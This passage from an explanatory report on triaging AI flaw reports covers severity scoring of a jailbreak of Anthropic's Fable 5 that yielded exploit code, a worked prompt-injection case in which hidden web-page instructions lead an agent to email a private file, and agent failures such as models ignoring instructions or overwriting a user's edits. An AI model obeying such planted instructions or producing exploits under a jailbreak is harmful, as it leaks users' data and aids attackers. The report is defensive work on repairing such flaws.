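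Moussouris was partly right about the repair. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Scoring Amazon's report

On Anthropic's scale, the disagreement is almost entirely about capability gain. The technique took little skill and was easy to find, so it would score high on the last two axes. But if it gave attackers nothing new, its capability gain would be zero, which makes the level CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. If it gave them access to the abilities of Mythos 5, the level would be high or critical.

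Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but much weaker evidence that the technique is not. Amazon's researchers had tried it on code with known vulnerabilities, and a model that finds an easy vulnerability might also find a hard one if given harder code. The scale rates jailbreaks by what they make possible, but a report usually contains only what the reporter tried.

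The blogger thezvi suggested a better experiment in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. It would use real code with an unrepaired vulnerability that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the vulnerability was would try to exploit it with Fable 5 and the jailbreak, and others would try with the two weaker models. If only the Fable 5 user succeeded, the government was right about the danger. If everyone failed, the jailbreak probably added little, although the test would need many pieces of code to rule out an occasional success.

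The exploit demonstration also shows that a flaw can break a policy and still have low severity. Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, the safeguards should block exploit development, but the company often allows the lower-risk activity of finding vulnerabilities that other models can find. One output in Amazon's report therefore seems to fall in the blocked category, even though Anthropic described the episode as routine defensive work. Anthropic can consistently call that output a failure of the safeguards and say that it helped attackers very little. But its first statement mentioned only the identification of minor vulnerabilities, which made the failure sound smaller than it was.

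In Anthropic's draft, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise a flaw's level. Moussouris thought that the problem had no real fix, but she gave this as a reason to leave the model alone, because the behaviour was mostly useful. A flaw that nobody can repair is more serious only if it does harm, so the scorer should apply this adjustment only after finding some capability gain.

### Developers who grade themselves

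In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic assessed a flaw in its own product, and the government assessed it without publishing its evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the problem of developers assessing their own products is common. Developers usually rate a jailbreak's severity by rules that outsiders can't see, and they have a reason to rate it low, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. A jailbreak that gets the top rating from one company may hardly interest another. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that those developers dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for repairs.

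The terms of Anthropic's biology bounty support part of this complaint. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an "internal grading rubric" that measures how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic keeps full discretion over the result, and a researcher who thinks the grade is too low can't check it against the rubric.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them. An independent expert would hear appeals, and a developer that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and have to include the case in published statistics. Later, an outside organisation would do all the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft as a first step.

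The draft answers some of their criticism. It makes the criteria public, Anthropic's competitors are helping to write it, and Anthropic has asked academics, governments and civil society for objections. It also gives a practical reason for involving developers, which is that measuring capability gain requires access to unreleased models and to findings that would be dangerous to publish.

But a public rubric does not make the grader independent. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software companies maintaining the scale for their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to own the scale. Its author has a role in OWASP's competing scale, which is a reason for some caution. Outside graders have interests too. A researcher paid by severity has a reason to rate a finding highly. The finders of the Java vulnerability scored it 9.2 and the software's makers scored it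 8.1, which is what one would expect if both sides leaned a little in their own favour.

The simplest check would be for the developer and the reporter to score the four axes separately before they discuss the case. If they agree, they don't need an outside judge. If they differ by two levels, the scores show which axis they disagree on, and an expert can examine that one question. In Amazon's case, everyone would have known to focus on the capability test on the first day.

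### Do models and people agree on severity?

A developer with thousands of reports will want a language model to do the first scoring. The most encouraging evidence comes from software vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini et al., 2026) describes vulnerabilities that the model found in real programs. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and a severity within one level in 98%.

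This agreement is more impressive the more varied the ratings were. Suppose the contractors and the model both rated 80% of the reports "high" and the rest "critical". They would agree on 68% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.66. If both had spread their ratings evenly over four levels, chance agreement would be only 25%, and kappa would be about 0.85. It also matters whether the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, since people tend to stay close to a rating they have already seen.

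Even the higher kappa would be weak evidence about agreement on reports of model misbehaviour. Experts can often demonstrate the consequences of a software vulnerability, such as an attacker taking control of the program, and the profession has spent decades agreeing on which consequences are worst. To rate a jailbreak, the scorer has to know what attackers could already do without it. The reports in the experiment also came from one model in a consistent style, while jailbreak reports come from strangers who may exaggerate or leave things out.

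Research on jailbreak answers covers only part of severity. *JADES* (2025) breaks a harmful question into smaller ones, finds the sentences that answer each, and scores every answer on five levels from 0 to 1. If three smaller questions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model answers the first fully, the second halfway and the third not at all, the total is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.65. The method agreed with human labels about whether a jailbreak had succeeded in 98.5% of 400 examples. But those labels are yes-or-no judgements of success, and a complete answer to a harmful question may still contain only information available in a library.

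Anthropic also has Claude rate conversations for priority. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, compared the results with those of a stronger classifier. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged and 94% of those the classifier had rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This is useful for sorting a queue, since the worst cases are the least likely to be missed. But both systems are AI and may make the same mistakes, and the task is to find misuse in a conversation, not to judge how serious a reported flaw is.

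To test a model's severity ratings for flaw reports, a developer could have three experts score 200 old reports on each axis, without seeing one another's answers or the model's, and then treat the model as a fourth scorer. If the experts' average kappa with one another was 0.5 and the model's average kappa with them was also 0.5, the model would be about as good as another expert. More training on the same labels would not help much until the developer clarified the scale.

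## Who should fix it

After deciding that a report is valid, new and serious, a triager has to assign it to somebody who can repair the flaw. Assignment takes a lot of time on large projects. Eclipse received 3,426 reports in the first four months of 2005, and Anvik, Hiew and Murphy (2006), in *Who Should Fix This Bug?*, estimated that triaging them took two person-hours a day. Researchers have tried to automate assignment with programs that learn from past repairs. This works moderately well for software, but it assumes that each fault has an owner, and a flaw in an AI model may have several possible owners or none.

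### Learning from past repairs

Anvik and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on nine months of reports from Eclipse and Firefox, with each developer as a category. The program counted the words in each report's title and description and learned which words were common in the reports each developer had fixed. It then suggested a few developers for each new report, and the triager chose one, since the program had no information about who was busy or on holiday.

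The difficult part was finding out who had fixed the old reports, because the "assigned to" field often held only a default email address. The researchers wrote separate rules for each project. For Firefox, they credited whoever had submitted the last approved patch, and for Eclipse, whoever had marked the report as fixed. Even so, they could not label 49% of the Firefox reports, mostly because developers had closed them without a fix.

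They also removed developers who had left or who rarely fixed anything. Dropping people with almost no recent fixes cut the number of Firefox candidates from 414 to 94 and raised precision from 23% to 59%.

The final precision was 57% for Eclipse and 64% for Firefox, though the Firefox test had only 22 reports. In both tests, a suggestion counted as correct if the developer was suitable, even if somebody else fixed the bug. On the gcc compiler, precision was about 6%, partly because one developer had fixed so many bugs that the program learned little about anyone else.

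### Following reports that change hands

Developers often pass a report on because the faulty code isn't theirs. Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann studied about 450,000 reports in *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (2009) and found that 44% of confirmed Eclipse bugs and 37% of confirmed Mozilla bugs were reassigned at least once. Each reassignment took 50 days on average.

They used these histories to draw a graph in which developers are points and reassignments are links. In their worked example, developer A passed one report to B, one to C and one to F, which gives no hint about where A's next report should go. But D eventually fixed two of the three reports, and E fixed the other. The graph therefore links A directly to the people who made the repairs:

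probability of a link from A to D = reports A passed on that D fixed ÷ all reports A passed on = 2/3

If the classifier suggests A for a new report, the triager can see that D is the best person to try next. The calculation leaves out who had the report before A. It also gives a probability of 100% to any link based on a single report, so the researchers could set a minimum number of reassignments for each link.

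In tests on past reports, the graph shortened the chains by up to 72% and raised the accuracy of automatic assignment by up to 23 percentage points. Some reassignments bring in a second expert, though, and skipping those could make the repair worse.

### Language models as assigners

Recent systems use language models to read the reports. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (Kiashemshaki, Khosravani et al., 2025) fine-tunes a small DeepSeek model on pairs of reports and developers, and restricts its choices to a list of real names. *TriagerX* (Al Mamun, Uddin et al., 2025) combines two older language models with a score for each developer's past work on similar reports. TianoForge (Siavash et al.) gives a general-purpose model the report and examples of earlier assignments.

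| Study | Project | Test reports | First suggestion right | Right name in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiashemshaki and colleagues | Eclipse's Java tools, 2007–2015 | 1,612 | 15.6% | 47.5% |
| | Mozilla, 1999–2021 | about 11,050 | 1.3% | 75.3% |
| | Eclipse's Java tools, early 2025 | 200 | 83% | 99% |
| | Mozilla, early 2025 | 200 | 61.5% | 72% |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | OpenJ9, software for running Java programs | 382 | 32.7% | 80.7% |
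| | TypeScript, a programming language | 1,129 | 35.3% | 83.0% |
| Siavash and colleagues | EDK II | 37 | 97.3% | not measured |

Test design affects these results at least as much as the choice of model. Al Mamun and colleagues trained on the oldest 90% of reports and tested on the newest 10%, which matches how the tool would be used in a real tracker. For the two long periods, Kiashemshaki and colleagues split the reports at random, so their model could train on reports filed years after the ones it was tested on. An older graph-based method still ranked the right developer first more often on both projects, about 23% of the time.

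The long Mozilla test also had a strange result, with the right name first for 1.3% of reports but in the first two for 74.3%. This could be because a default account was the recorded answer for most reports and the model usually listed it second. If so, the 75.3% is little evidence that the model can find the right person.

TianoForge's best result, with GPT-5.5, is less impressive than it looks because the test was very easy. For each report, the prompt included the other 36 with their correct answers. It also contained hints that named the developer for particular kinds of bug, such as build errors in the cryptography package. A project could reasonably write such hints for its own use, but the test doesn't show how well the model would do without the hints or after the named developers had left.

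Choosing the assignment method separately for each report might help. In *Recommending Bug Assignment Approaches for Individual Bug Reports*, Song and Chaparro (2023) ran three methods on 2,249 reports and found that the methods' performance varied from report to report. They suspect that the methods don't use some of the information that developers rely on when assigning reports by hand.

### Teams are easier to predict than people

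Large projects usually assign reports to teams or modules, according to *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2021) describes the same practice at the telecommunications company Ericsson.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested a model that assigns OpenJ9 reports to developers or components using only the report's text. It picked the right developer out of 50 for 27.2% of reports and the right component out of nine for 78.2%. Each component belonged to a different team.

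Having fewer options can only be part of the explanation, because the same kind of model scored 34.5% on Google's Chromium browser with 1,032 developers to choose from. There are also more examples to learn from for each team than for each developer. OpenJ9's 3,375 training reports average 68 per developer and would average 375 per component. People on the same team also often do interchangeable work. Different developers fixed two nearly identical OpenJ9 reports, so a program that learned from one and suggested the same developer for the other would be marked wrong, even though that developer could probably have fixed it.

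Accuracy falls over time because people change jobs. If the author of the photo editor's file-loading code moves to another team in March, a classifier trained in February will keep sending her reports about accented filenames. TriagerX reduces this problem by giving recent work more weight:

weight of a past contribution = e^(−λ*t*)

Here *t* is the contribution's age in days. The best setting for OpenJ9 was λ = 0.01, which halves a contribution's weight every 69 days. For TypeScript it was 0.001, which takes almost two years to halve the weight. Each project therefore has to find its own setting.

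Tests by Kiashemshaki and colleagues also suggest that turnover lowers accuracy, which was far higher on six months of reports than on many years of them. However, the shorter period also had fewer candidates, so turnover explains only part of the difference.

Team names stay useful as labels for longer than people's names, unless the company reorganises. When two components merge, somebody has to relabel the old reports, or the classifier will recommend a team that no longer exists. AI developers would also be short of training examples, as they are for finding duplicates. Google's first year of AI reports would provide about 23 examples for each of six teams, and the products would probably change before many more reports arrived.

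### Does every flaw have an owner?

Even in software, many reports describe problems that no developer on the project can fix. Gön, Dinç and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports*, cite a count in which about 22% of 121,855 Eclipse reports were invalid, meaning they needed no change to the code. The user may have chosen the wrong settings, or the fault may be in another organisation's system. Support staff can still explain these problems.

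AI flaws often have too many possible owners. Suppose an AI agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and emails a private file to a stranger. A developer could prevent this in at least six places.

| Place | Possible repair | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add texts that quote instructions without anyone obeying them | Data team |
| Later training | Reward the model for ignoring instructions on web pages | Model training team |
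| Safeguard classifier | Detect hidden instructions before the model reads the page | Safeguards team |
| System prompt | Tell the model to treat web pages only as information | Product team |
| Tools and surrounding software | Ask the user before emailing a file to a new address | Agent's engineers |
| Product rules | Don't allow web browsing and email in the same task | Product managers |

If another company built the agent on the developer's model, that company probably controls the last three places and the developer controls the first two. Either might run the classifier.

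A classifier trained on past assignments would learn which of these repairs people usually chose. Those choices might reflect which team was least busy or had complained least, and they wouldn't show which repair works best.

### Failures between the model and its software

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on who fixes such failures. An agent's *harness* is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls, returns the results and manages the conversation's history. The researchers looked for failures that happen only when the model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly.

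A model using the CrewAI framework called a tool for asking a colleague a question but didn't specify which colleague. The harness passed the empty value on, and the tool failed with an obscure error message. The model should have supplied the name, and the harness should have checked that it did.

Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 issues from four open-source projects: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered out feature requests, bugs that did not involve the model, and issues with little discussion, then read the remaining 3,037. Of these, 255 (8.4%) depended on both the model and the harness.

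The 255 cases were classified by symptom and by the model behaviour that triggered them. The agent produced a wrong result with no warning in 108 cases, crashed in 71, showed an error message instead of a normal answer in 34, got stuck in a loop of repeated attempts in 33, and hung in 9.

| Trigger | Reports | Developers changed the harness | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores task instructions | 67 | 11 | 22 |
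| Tool call contains an unexpected value | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| Output has the wrong format | 49 | 18 | 5 |
| Harness can't handle a valid action | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Model invents a fact or action | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Empty response | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Too much text for the model's memory | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Model calls a tool or option that doesn't exist | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 255 | 62 | 39 |

The harness strongly affects what the user sees. When a tool call contained an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, while Gemini-CLI most often let the model keep retrying. A program that assigned reports by symptom could therefore send reports of the same model behaviour to different teams.

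Users and developers also disagreed about where to fix flaws. In 66% of the reports, users blamed the harness or wrote a change to it. Developers accepted a harness change in 24% and blamed the model in 15%. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's edits, and the user suggested checking whether a file had changed before letting the agent modify it. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

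In the remaining 60% of reports, developers either didn't clearly say where to make a repair or never replied, so a classifier couldn't learn from them. Even the other 40% are doubtful as training data, because developers tend to repair what they control. LangChain's developers can't retrain the models their users choose, whereas OpenAI makes both Codex and the model it usually runs on.

These figures don't measure how often AI bugs lack an owner. The researchers selected failures with two contributing parts, and the other 2,782 issues they read did not depend on a specific model output. Ordinary assignment may work well for most of those. The reports were also mostly about agents that did their work badly, and developers might respond differently to a safety flaw.

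### Replaying a failure with one part changed

A developer can run experiments to find out which repairs work. The triager saves everything needed to repeat the failure and measures how often it recurs, then changes one component at a time and measures again after each change. If a change makes the failure disappear, the owner of that component can fix it.

Suppose the agent that leaks files does so in 60 of 100 attempts. The triager runs another 100 attempts after each change, with these invented results:

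| Component changed | Leaks before | Leaks after |
|---|---|---|
| None, as a check | 60 | 61 |
| System prompt: replaced with last month's version | 60 | 57 |
| Classifier: replaced with a stricter one | 60 | 30 |
| Model: replaced with one trained to ignore such instructions | 60 | 4 |
| Email tool: asks the user before sending | 60 | 0 |

The result for the old system prompt could easily be due to chance, so the recent prompt change probably didn't cause the flaw. The stricter classifier helps but isn't enough. The new model and the new email tool are each nearly enough on their own.

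Two components can both be sufficient because the leak requires several things to happen in a row. The classifier misses the hidden instructions, the model obeys them, and the email tool sends the file. With the original components, the rates might be

0.80 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.60.

If the new model obeys only 5% of the time, the total falls to 0.80 × 0.05 × 1.00, or 4%. If the tool never sends the file, the total is zero however often the model obeys. The leak needed every component, so it makes no sense to ask which one was at fault.

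The developer still has to choose between changing the email tool and retraining the model. Changing the tool might take a few days, but it protects only this product and relies on users reading the question. If 10% of them approve without looking, 6% of attempts will still leak a file. Retraining takes longer but also protects other products that use the model. For a serious flaw, the triager should probably assign both repairs, with the email tool first.

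Changing one component at a time can also miss a repair. Suppose the agent can leak the file by email or by uploading it to a website, and tries one when the other is blocked. Blocking either route alone might barely reduce the leaks, while blocking both would stop them. If single changes don't help, the triager can test pairs. Five components make ten pairs, which requires 1,000 more attempts at 100 per pair, so this is practical only for severe flaws.

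Saved outputs can reduce the number of test runs needed. Chen and colleagues suggest recording the model output that triggered the failure and feeding it directly to the harness. In the example, the triager would save the model's instruction to email the file and give it to the new email tool. One run might be enough to show that the tool asks before sending, even if the model produces that instruction only once in 100 attempts. To test a new model, the triager can give it everything the old model had received just before the mistake.

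Each test should also include ordinary tasks, because a new model might stop the leaks only because the agent crashes before it can send anything. Harnesses often expect output in a particular format, which a different model may not produce. In the LangChain reports, 18 of the 23 failures caused by wrongly formatted output were crashes.

A good result from a new model shows that the training team can provide a fix, but finding out which training examples caused the improvement would take further training runs.

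Chen and colleagues did not test their proposal, so its usefulness for assigning reports is still unknown. If a developer ran such tests, it could train a classifier on the results to learn which changes had stopped similar failures, which is better information than who had handled them. The developer would have to repeat some tests after each major model release, because a repair that worked on the old model might be unnecessary or useless on the new one.

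### Between teams and between companies

Triagers may have to decide which organisation or programme should handle a report before they assign it to a component. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage submissions to its public Safety Bug Bounty and may move reports between the safety and security programmes "depending on scope and ownership." A missing permission check that lets a user open another person's files belongs to the security programme, while a web page that hijacks an agent and makes it hand over the files belongs to the safety programme. A reporter who sees only the leaked file may not know which happened, so it makes sense for OpenAI to move the report if needed.

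OpenAI also considers flaws outside its listed categories if they could directly harm users and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." The second condition keeps out reports that nobody could act on, but it may also exclude serious flaws with no obvious repair, which most need investigation.

When a flaw affects several companies, who should fix it depends on what they share. If the fault is in a common harness such as LangChain, its maintainers can fix it once and each company can install the update. If one jailbreak technique works on separately trained models, each developer has to fix its own model. And if a company's agent uses another developer's model, the two may need to run the replay tests together, because each can change only some of the components. They would also have to remove private data from the saved conversation before sharing it.

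The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has long handled software flaws that affect several suppliers. It contacts the suppliers privately, helps them agree on what to do, and normally publishes the flaw after 45 days even if some haven't fixed it. It has also done this for jailbreaks, publishing a note in April 2025 about two techniques that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

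A 45-day limit may suit some AI repairs better than others. Anthropic took about three weeks to put a new classifier in place after Amazon's report on Fable 5, but fixing a flaw that requires a new model could take much longer. CERT/CC can't make a developer repair anything, so it helps mainly by making sure that every affected developer knows about the flaw and has a deadline.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, provides a more private channel. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help a developer test its own models against a jailbreak found on a competitor's model before the technique becomes public. But companies outside the forum don't automatically receive the information, and an outside researcher can't use the agreement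 to send a report to everyone affected.

Sharing a flaw more widely also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among ten recipients is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A coordinator could reduce this risk by testing the technique on each company's models and sending the full details only to the companies whose models fail. A reporter who chooses the recipients through FLARE-AI may not have access to all the models needed for these tests.

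Whoever coordinates the response to a flaw should also track each developer's repair separately. If all developers shared one status, the first company to finish could mark the flaw as fixed while the same technique still worked on other companies' models.

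## How accurate triage is in use

Triaging a report takes several decisions, and a mistake in any of them can delay the report or cause it to be lost. Suppose a triage system decides whether a report is valid, whether it is a duplicate, how severe it is and who should fix it, and gets each decision right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system gets all four right for about 66% of reports (0.9⁴). To get all four right for 90% of reports, it would need to be about 97.4% accurate on each decision.

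The errors may not be independent, since a confusing report can cause errors at several steps. Overall accuracy would be 90% if all four steps failed on exactly the same reports, and 60% if no two steps failed on the same report.

Wrongly closing a report is also much worse than giving it the wrong severity or owner. Out of 100 reports of real, new flaws, the validity check would wrongly close 10, and the duplicate check would wrongly close 9 of the remaining 90. Of the 81 still open, about 66 would get the right severity and owner. The other 15 would probably be handled late, but somebody could still correct the rating or pass the report on. The 19 closed reports might never be looked at again. A developer should therefore measure the share of real flaws that triage wrongly closes separately from how long the others take to reach the right team.

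### Why scores on old reports can mislead

Researchers usually test triage tools on old reports, and how they split those reports into training and test sets affects the score. Suppose two people report the photo editor's accented-filename crash in the same week. A random split may put one report in the training set and the other in the test set, so the tool is tested on a bug whose answer it has already seen. In live use, when the first report of a new bug arrives, the tool hasn't trained on any other report of that bug.

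*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measured this effect on a different task, predicting which lines of code developers will soon remove. The score was the chance of ranking two lines in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 when the researchers split the training and test data by file, and 0.72 when they trained on earlier data and tested on later data. A third of the model's apparent advantage over guessing came from splitting by file, because lines that a programmer adds together tend to be kept or removed together.

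The labels may also be wrong. *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020) recounts a 2013 study in which Herzig and colleagues read 7,401 issue reports from five projects. They found that a third of the reports filed as bugs were something else, many of them requests for new features. Researchers often use bug reports to work out which files contain faults, and because of these errors, 39% of the files marked as faulty were marked by mistake. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeated the check on 11,295 reports that developers had linked to code changes. In the median project, 42.3% of the supposed bugs were mislabelled.

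Wrong labels can raise or lower a tool's measured accuracy. If 20% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a tool that is right 90% of the time will score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. But if reporters consistently file feature requests as bugs, a tool that learns to do the same will have those mistakes counted as correct.

### Automatic assignment at a Turkish bank

The most detailed figures from live use come from Softtech, the software subsidiary of Turkey's largest private bank. Softtech receives about 350 reports a day from bank clerks and customers and distributes them among roughly 50 development teams. A text classifier called IssueTAG has assigned all of these reports since January 2018 (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2021, *Automated Issue Assignment*). By November 2021 it had made 301,752 assignments.

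IssueTAG chose the right team for 83.1% of reports, compared with 86.4% for the help-desk clerks it replaced, which means about 12 more wrong assignments a day. Even so, it saved about five person-months of work a year, and the average time to resolve a report fell by about 20%. Of the staff who answered a survey, 79% agreed that it was useful.

The classifier may not account for all of the faster repairs, because the company changed its procedure at the same time. Misdirected reports used to go back to the help desk. Now the team that receives one passes it on directly, and often knows where to send it because IssueTAG's mistakes are usually between related teams. The company could have made this change without a classifier. Aktas also works for Softtech, so these are partly the company's own figures, though the paper describes the method in far more detail than most companies do.

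Before the launch, Aktas and Yilmaz's classifier scored 82% on random splits of six months of reports and 80% on the following month's reports, so here the random split exaggerated accuracy very little. The age of the training data mattered much more. A classifier trained on a single month of reports was right on 73% of the next month's reports and 52% of reports a year later. Training on a full year of recent data brought accuracy back to 82%. IssueTAG therefore checks its accuracy every day and retrains when it starts to fall.

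*Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* reports that Ericsson's assignment tool similarly makes mistakes when the tracker contains new product codes that nobody has yet matched to a module, and that staff usually correct this once monitoring reveals it.

Retraining can teach IssueTAG to repeat its own mistakes. It learns from the previous 12 months of reports and treats whichever team closed a report as the right one. A year after the launch, IssueTAG had made the first assignment for every report in that data. If a team received a neighbouring team's bug and fixed it anyway, the assignment would count as correct, and the next version would learn to repeat it. A rival tool that picked the neighbouring team would be marked wrong. Any developer that builds a test set from decisions its own tool influenced will have this problem.

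IssueTAG was also less accurate on reports with attachments, most of which were screenshots. *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2023) found that it was right for 80% of reports with attachments and 88% of those without. People who attached a screenshot wrote 29 words on average, compared with 41 for those who didn't. One report gave a screen code that had never appeared before and mentioned an attached error. The screenshot showed a generic "page not found" message, but the titles of the other open tabs showed that the fault was in the loan software. Adding text from the screenshots raised accuracy on reports with screenshots slightly, from 84.3% to 85.8%.

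### What bug-bounty companies report about themselves

Elastic, which makes search and security software, runs a bug bounty through the platform HackerOne. Its *Agents vs. agents* describes a triage system built on Claude. One AI agent assesses a report, and another makes its own assessment before it sees the first agent's conclusions. The system then tries to reproduce promising reports on a temporary machine that deletes itself. A typical report costs about $2 to process, while a senior engineer would spend 30 to 60 minutes on it.

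On 764 old reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. This figure is probably a little high, because the engineers had repeatedly written new rules to prevent the system's mistakes on old reports and may have based some of those rules on the test reports. They also learned that small samples can be misleading. When they tried rules that had looked good on 300 reports on all 3,317, the rules let through too many false reports of one type of attack and rejected too many real reports of another. Elastic says that performance on new reports is what matters and that it will publish a figure for this when it has enough data.

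People running a bounty programme most need to know how many valid reports the system rejects, and the published figures allow a rough estimate. On the 300-report sample, the system's accuracy was 84% and its precision was 68%. The estimate assumes that the system accepted 30% of the sample, which is about the share of reports it normally passes.

| | Accepted by the system | Rejected by the system | Total |
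|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61 | 19 | 80 |
| Invalid | 29 | 191 | 220 |
| Total | 90 | 210 | 300 |

On that assumption, the system would reject 19 of 80 valid reports, or about a quarter. An engineer makes the final decision on every report, so they could still accept these. But Elastic's system receives only the reports that HackerOne's own AI has passed, so any valid report rejected at that stage would be missing from the table.

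HackerOne also sells an agent that looks for duplicates. Pearson and Russchen write in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* that it cut the median time for a duplicate check from 94 seconds to 62, suggested at least one match for 92% of reports, and had "80–95% positive recommendation accuracy". If that accuracy is the share of reports with suggestions that got a correct match, 74% to 87% of all reports were duplicates, which seems too high for ordinary submissions. The figure may cover only some of the suggestions. Either way, it can't be compared with the recall at k that Zhang and colleagues measured.

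### The flood of machine-written reports

With language models, writing a convincing report takes almost no effort, but checking one still takes skilled work. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee writes that the number of HackerOne reports has more than doubled since February. Lee adds that duplicates have increased on programmes that cover public code, because many researchers run the same AI scanners on the same files.

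Estimates of how many reports are worthless vary a lot. HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, a sales page for a filtering service, puts invalid submissions at 60% to 80%. At curl, a widely used data transfer tool, the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5% by 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026).

Microsoft's experience is less bleak, but its queue had still grown tenfold to around 10,000 submissions a month, according to a conference talk recounted in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026). The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. Even at 24%, that takes at least 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of 15 engineers.

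Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, thinks people underestimate how hard triage is. Obviously bad reports take moments to close, but plausible ones take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Bugcrowd designed its queues to almost never reject a real vulnerability, which meant giving every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still thinks the principle is right but says nobody can sustain it at the current volume.

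Several organisations have responded by restricting who can report, or how much.

- **Apple** limited the number of reports a researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must wait 30 days or ask for a higher one.
- **Google** stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes its explanation that automated submissions had surged, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in early 2027.
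- **The Internet Bug Bounty**, which covers shared open-source software, also paused new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

Apple's limit soon delayed some real findings. Bynario, a seven-person security company, reported eight vulnerabilities to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, and Apple's system at first blocked it from reporting five of them. One let an attacker take full control of a Mac through its screen-sharing feature. According to TechSpot, such an exploit could sell for up to $200,000 on the black market.

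A limit on the number of reports can block valid ones too, because AI has made good researchers more productive as well as bad ones. Ellis accepts such limits as a stopgap but opposes them as a permanent policy, since an unreported vulnerability still exists. A limit that rises automatically after each confirmed report would do less harm than Apple's, though it would still slow down a newcomer with many real findings.

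Google's freeze does not cover flaws in its AI products, which go to a separate reward programme (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). AI flaw reports are as easy to mass-produce as software bug reports, since a script can generate thousands of variants of one jailbreak, but they are often much easier to check. Running a submitted prompt ten times needs no special environment and can happen before anyone reads the report. If the prompt works even once, the report would move up the queue, but ten refusals would not justify closing it. Triagers would still have the harder work of deciding which successful prompts are new and which are dangerous.

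### Sorting the reports that need no repair

Some projects hope to save time by having a language model work out why a report is invalid and reply to the reporter. Gön and colleagues tested this on reports that the Brave web browser's developers had closed without changing any code. The models had to choose among seven reasons, such as wrong settings, an outdated version, or a feature working as designed.

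Giving the models pages from Brave's wiki and similar old reports along with the new report hardly helped, raising the best average F1-score from 0.65 to 0.66. Models were good at recognising reports that nobody could reproduce, with an F1-score of up to 0.85, but very bad at recognising reports about outdated versions, where no score exceeded 0.29. The test had only 12 such reports, so the exact figure is unreliable. The weakness still matters for AI flaws, because the reporter often can't see which version of a model produced the answer.

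Some of the models' apparent errors were reasonable answers. When two of the researchers classified the same reports independently, their agreement had a kappa of 0.57, so no model could be expected to match the final labels much more closely than the people who made them.

More seriously, the team's hand check found that of 302 reports Brave had closed as needing no change, 60 described real defects that did need one. Another 23 did not contain enough information to decide. Not all of these were mistakes by Brave's triagers, since some of the labels only mean that nobody could reproduce the fault or that Brave chose not to fix it. Still, a tool trained to imitate those closures would learn to reject real bugs, and a test against the same closures would count those rejections as correct.

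### When a machine may close a report

Rejecting a worthless report saves perhaps an hour of review. Rejecting a real one can leave a flaw open for years, and Ellis points out two further costs: the researcher may stop reporting to that company, and the next person to find the flaw may prefer to use it. If *R* is the cost of a review and *L* is the expected loss from wrongly closing a real flaw, closing a report without a review is cheaper when

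probability that the report is real < *R* ÷ *L*.

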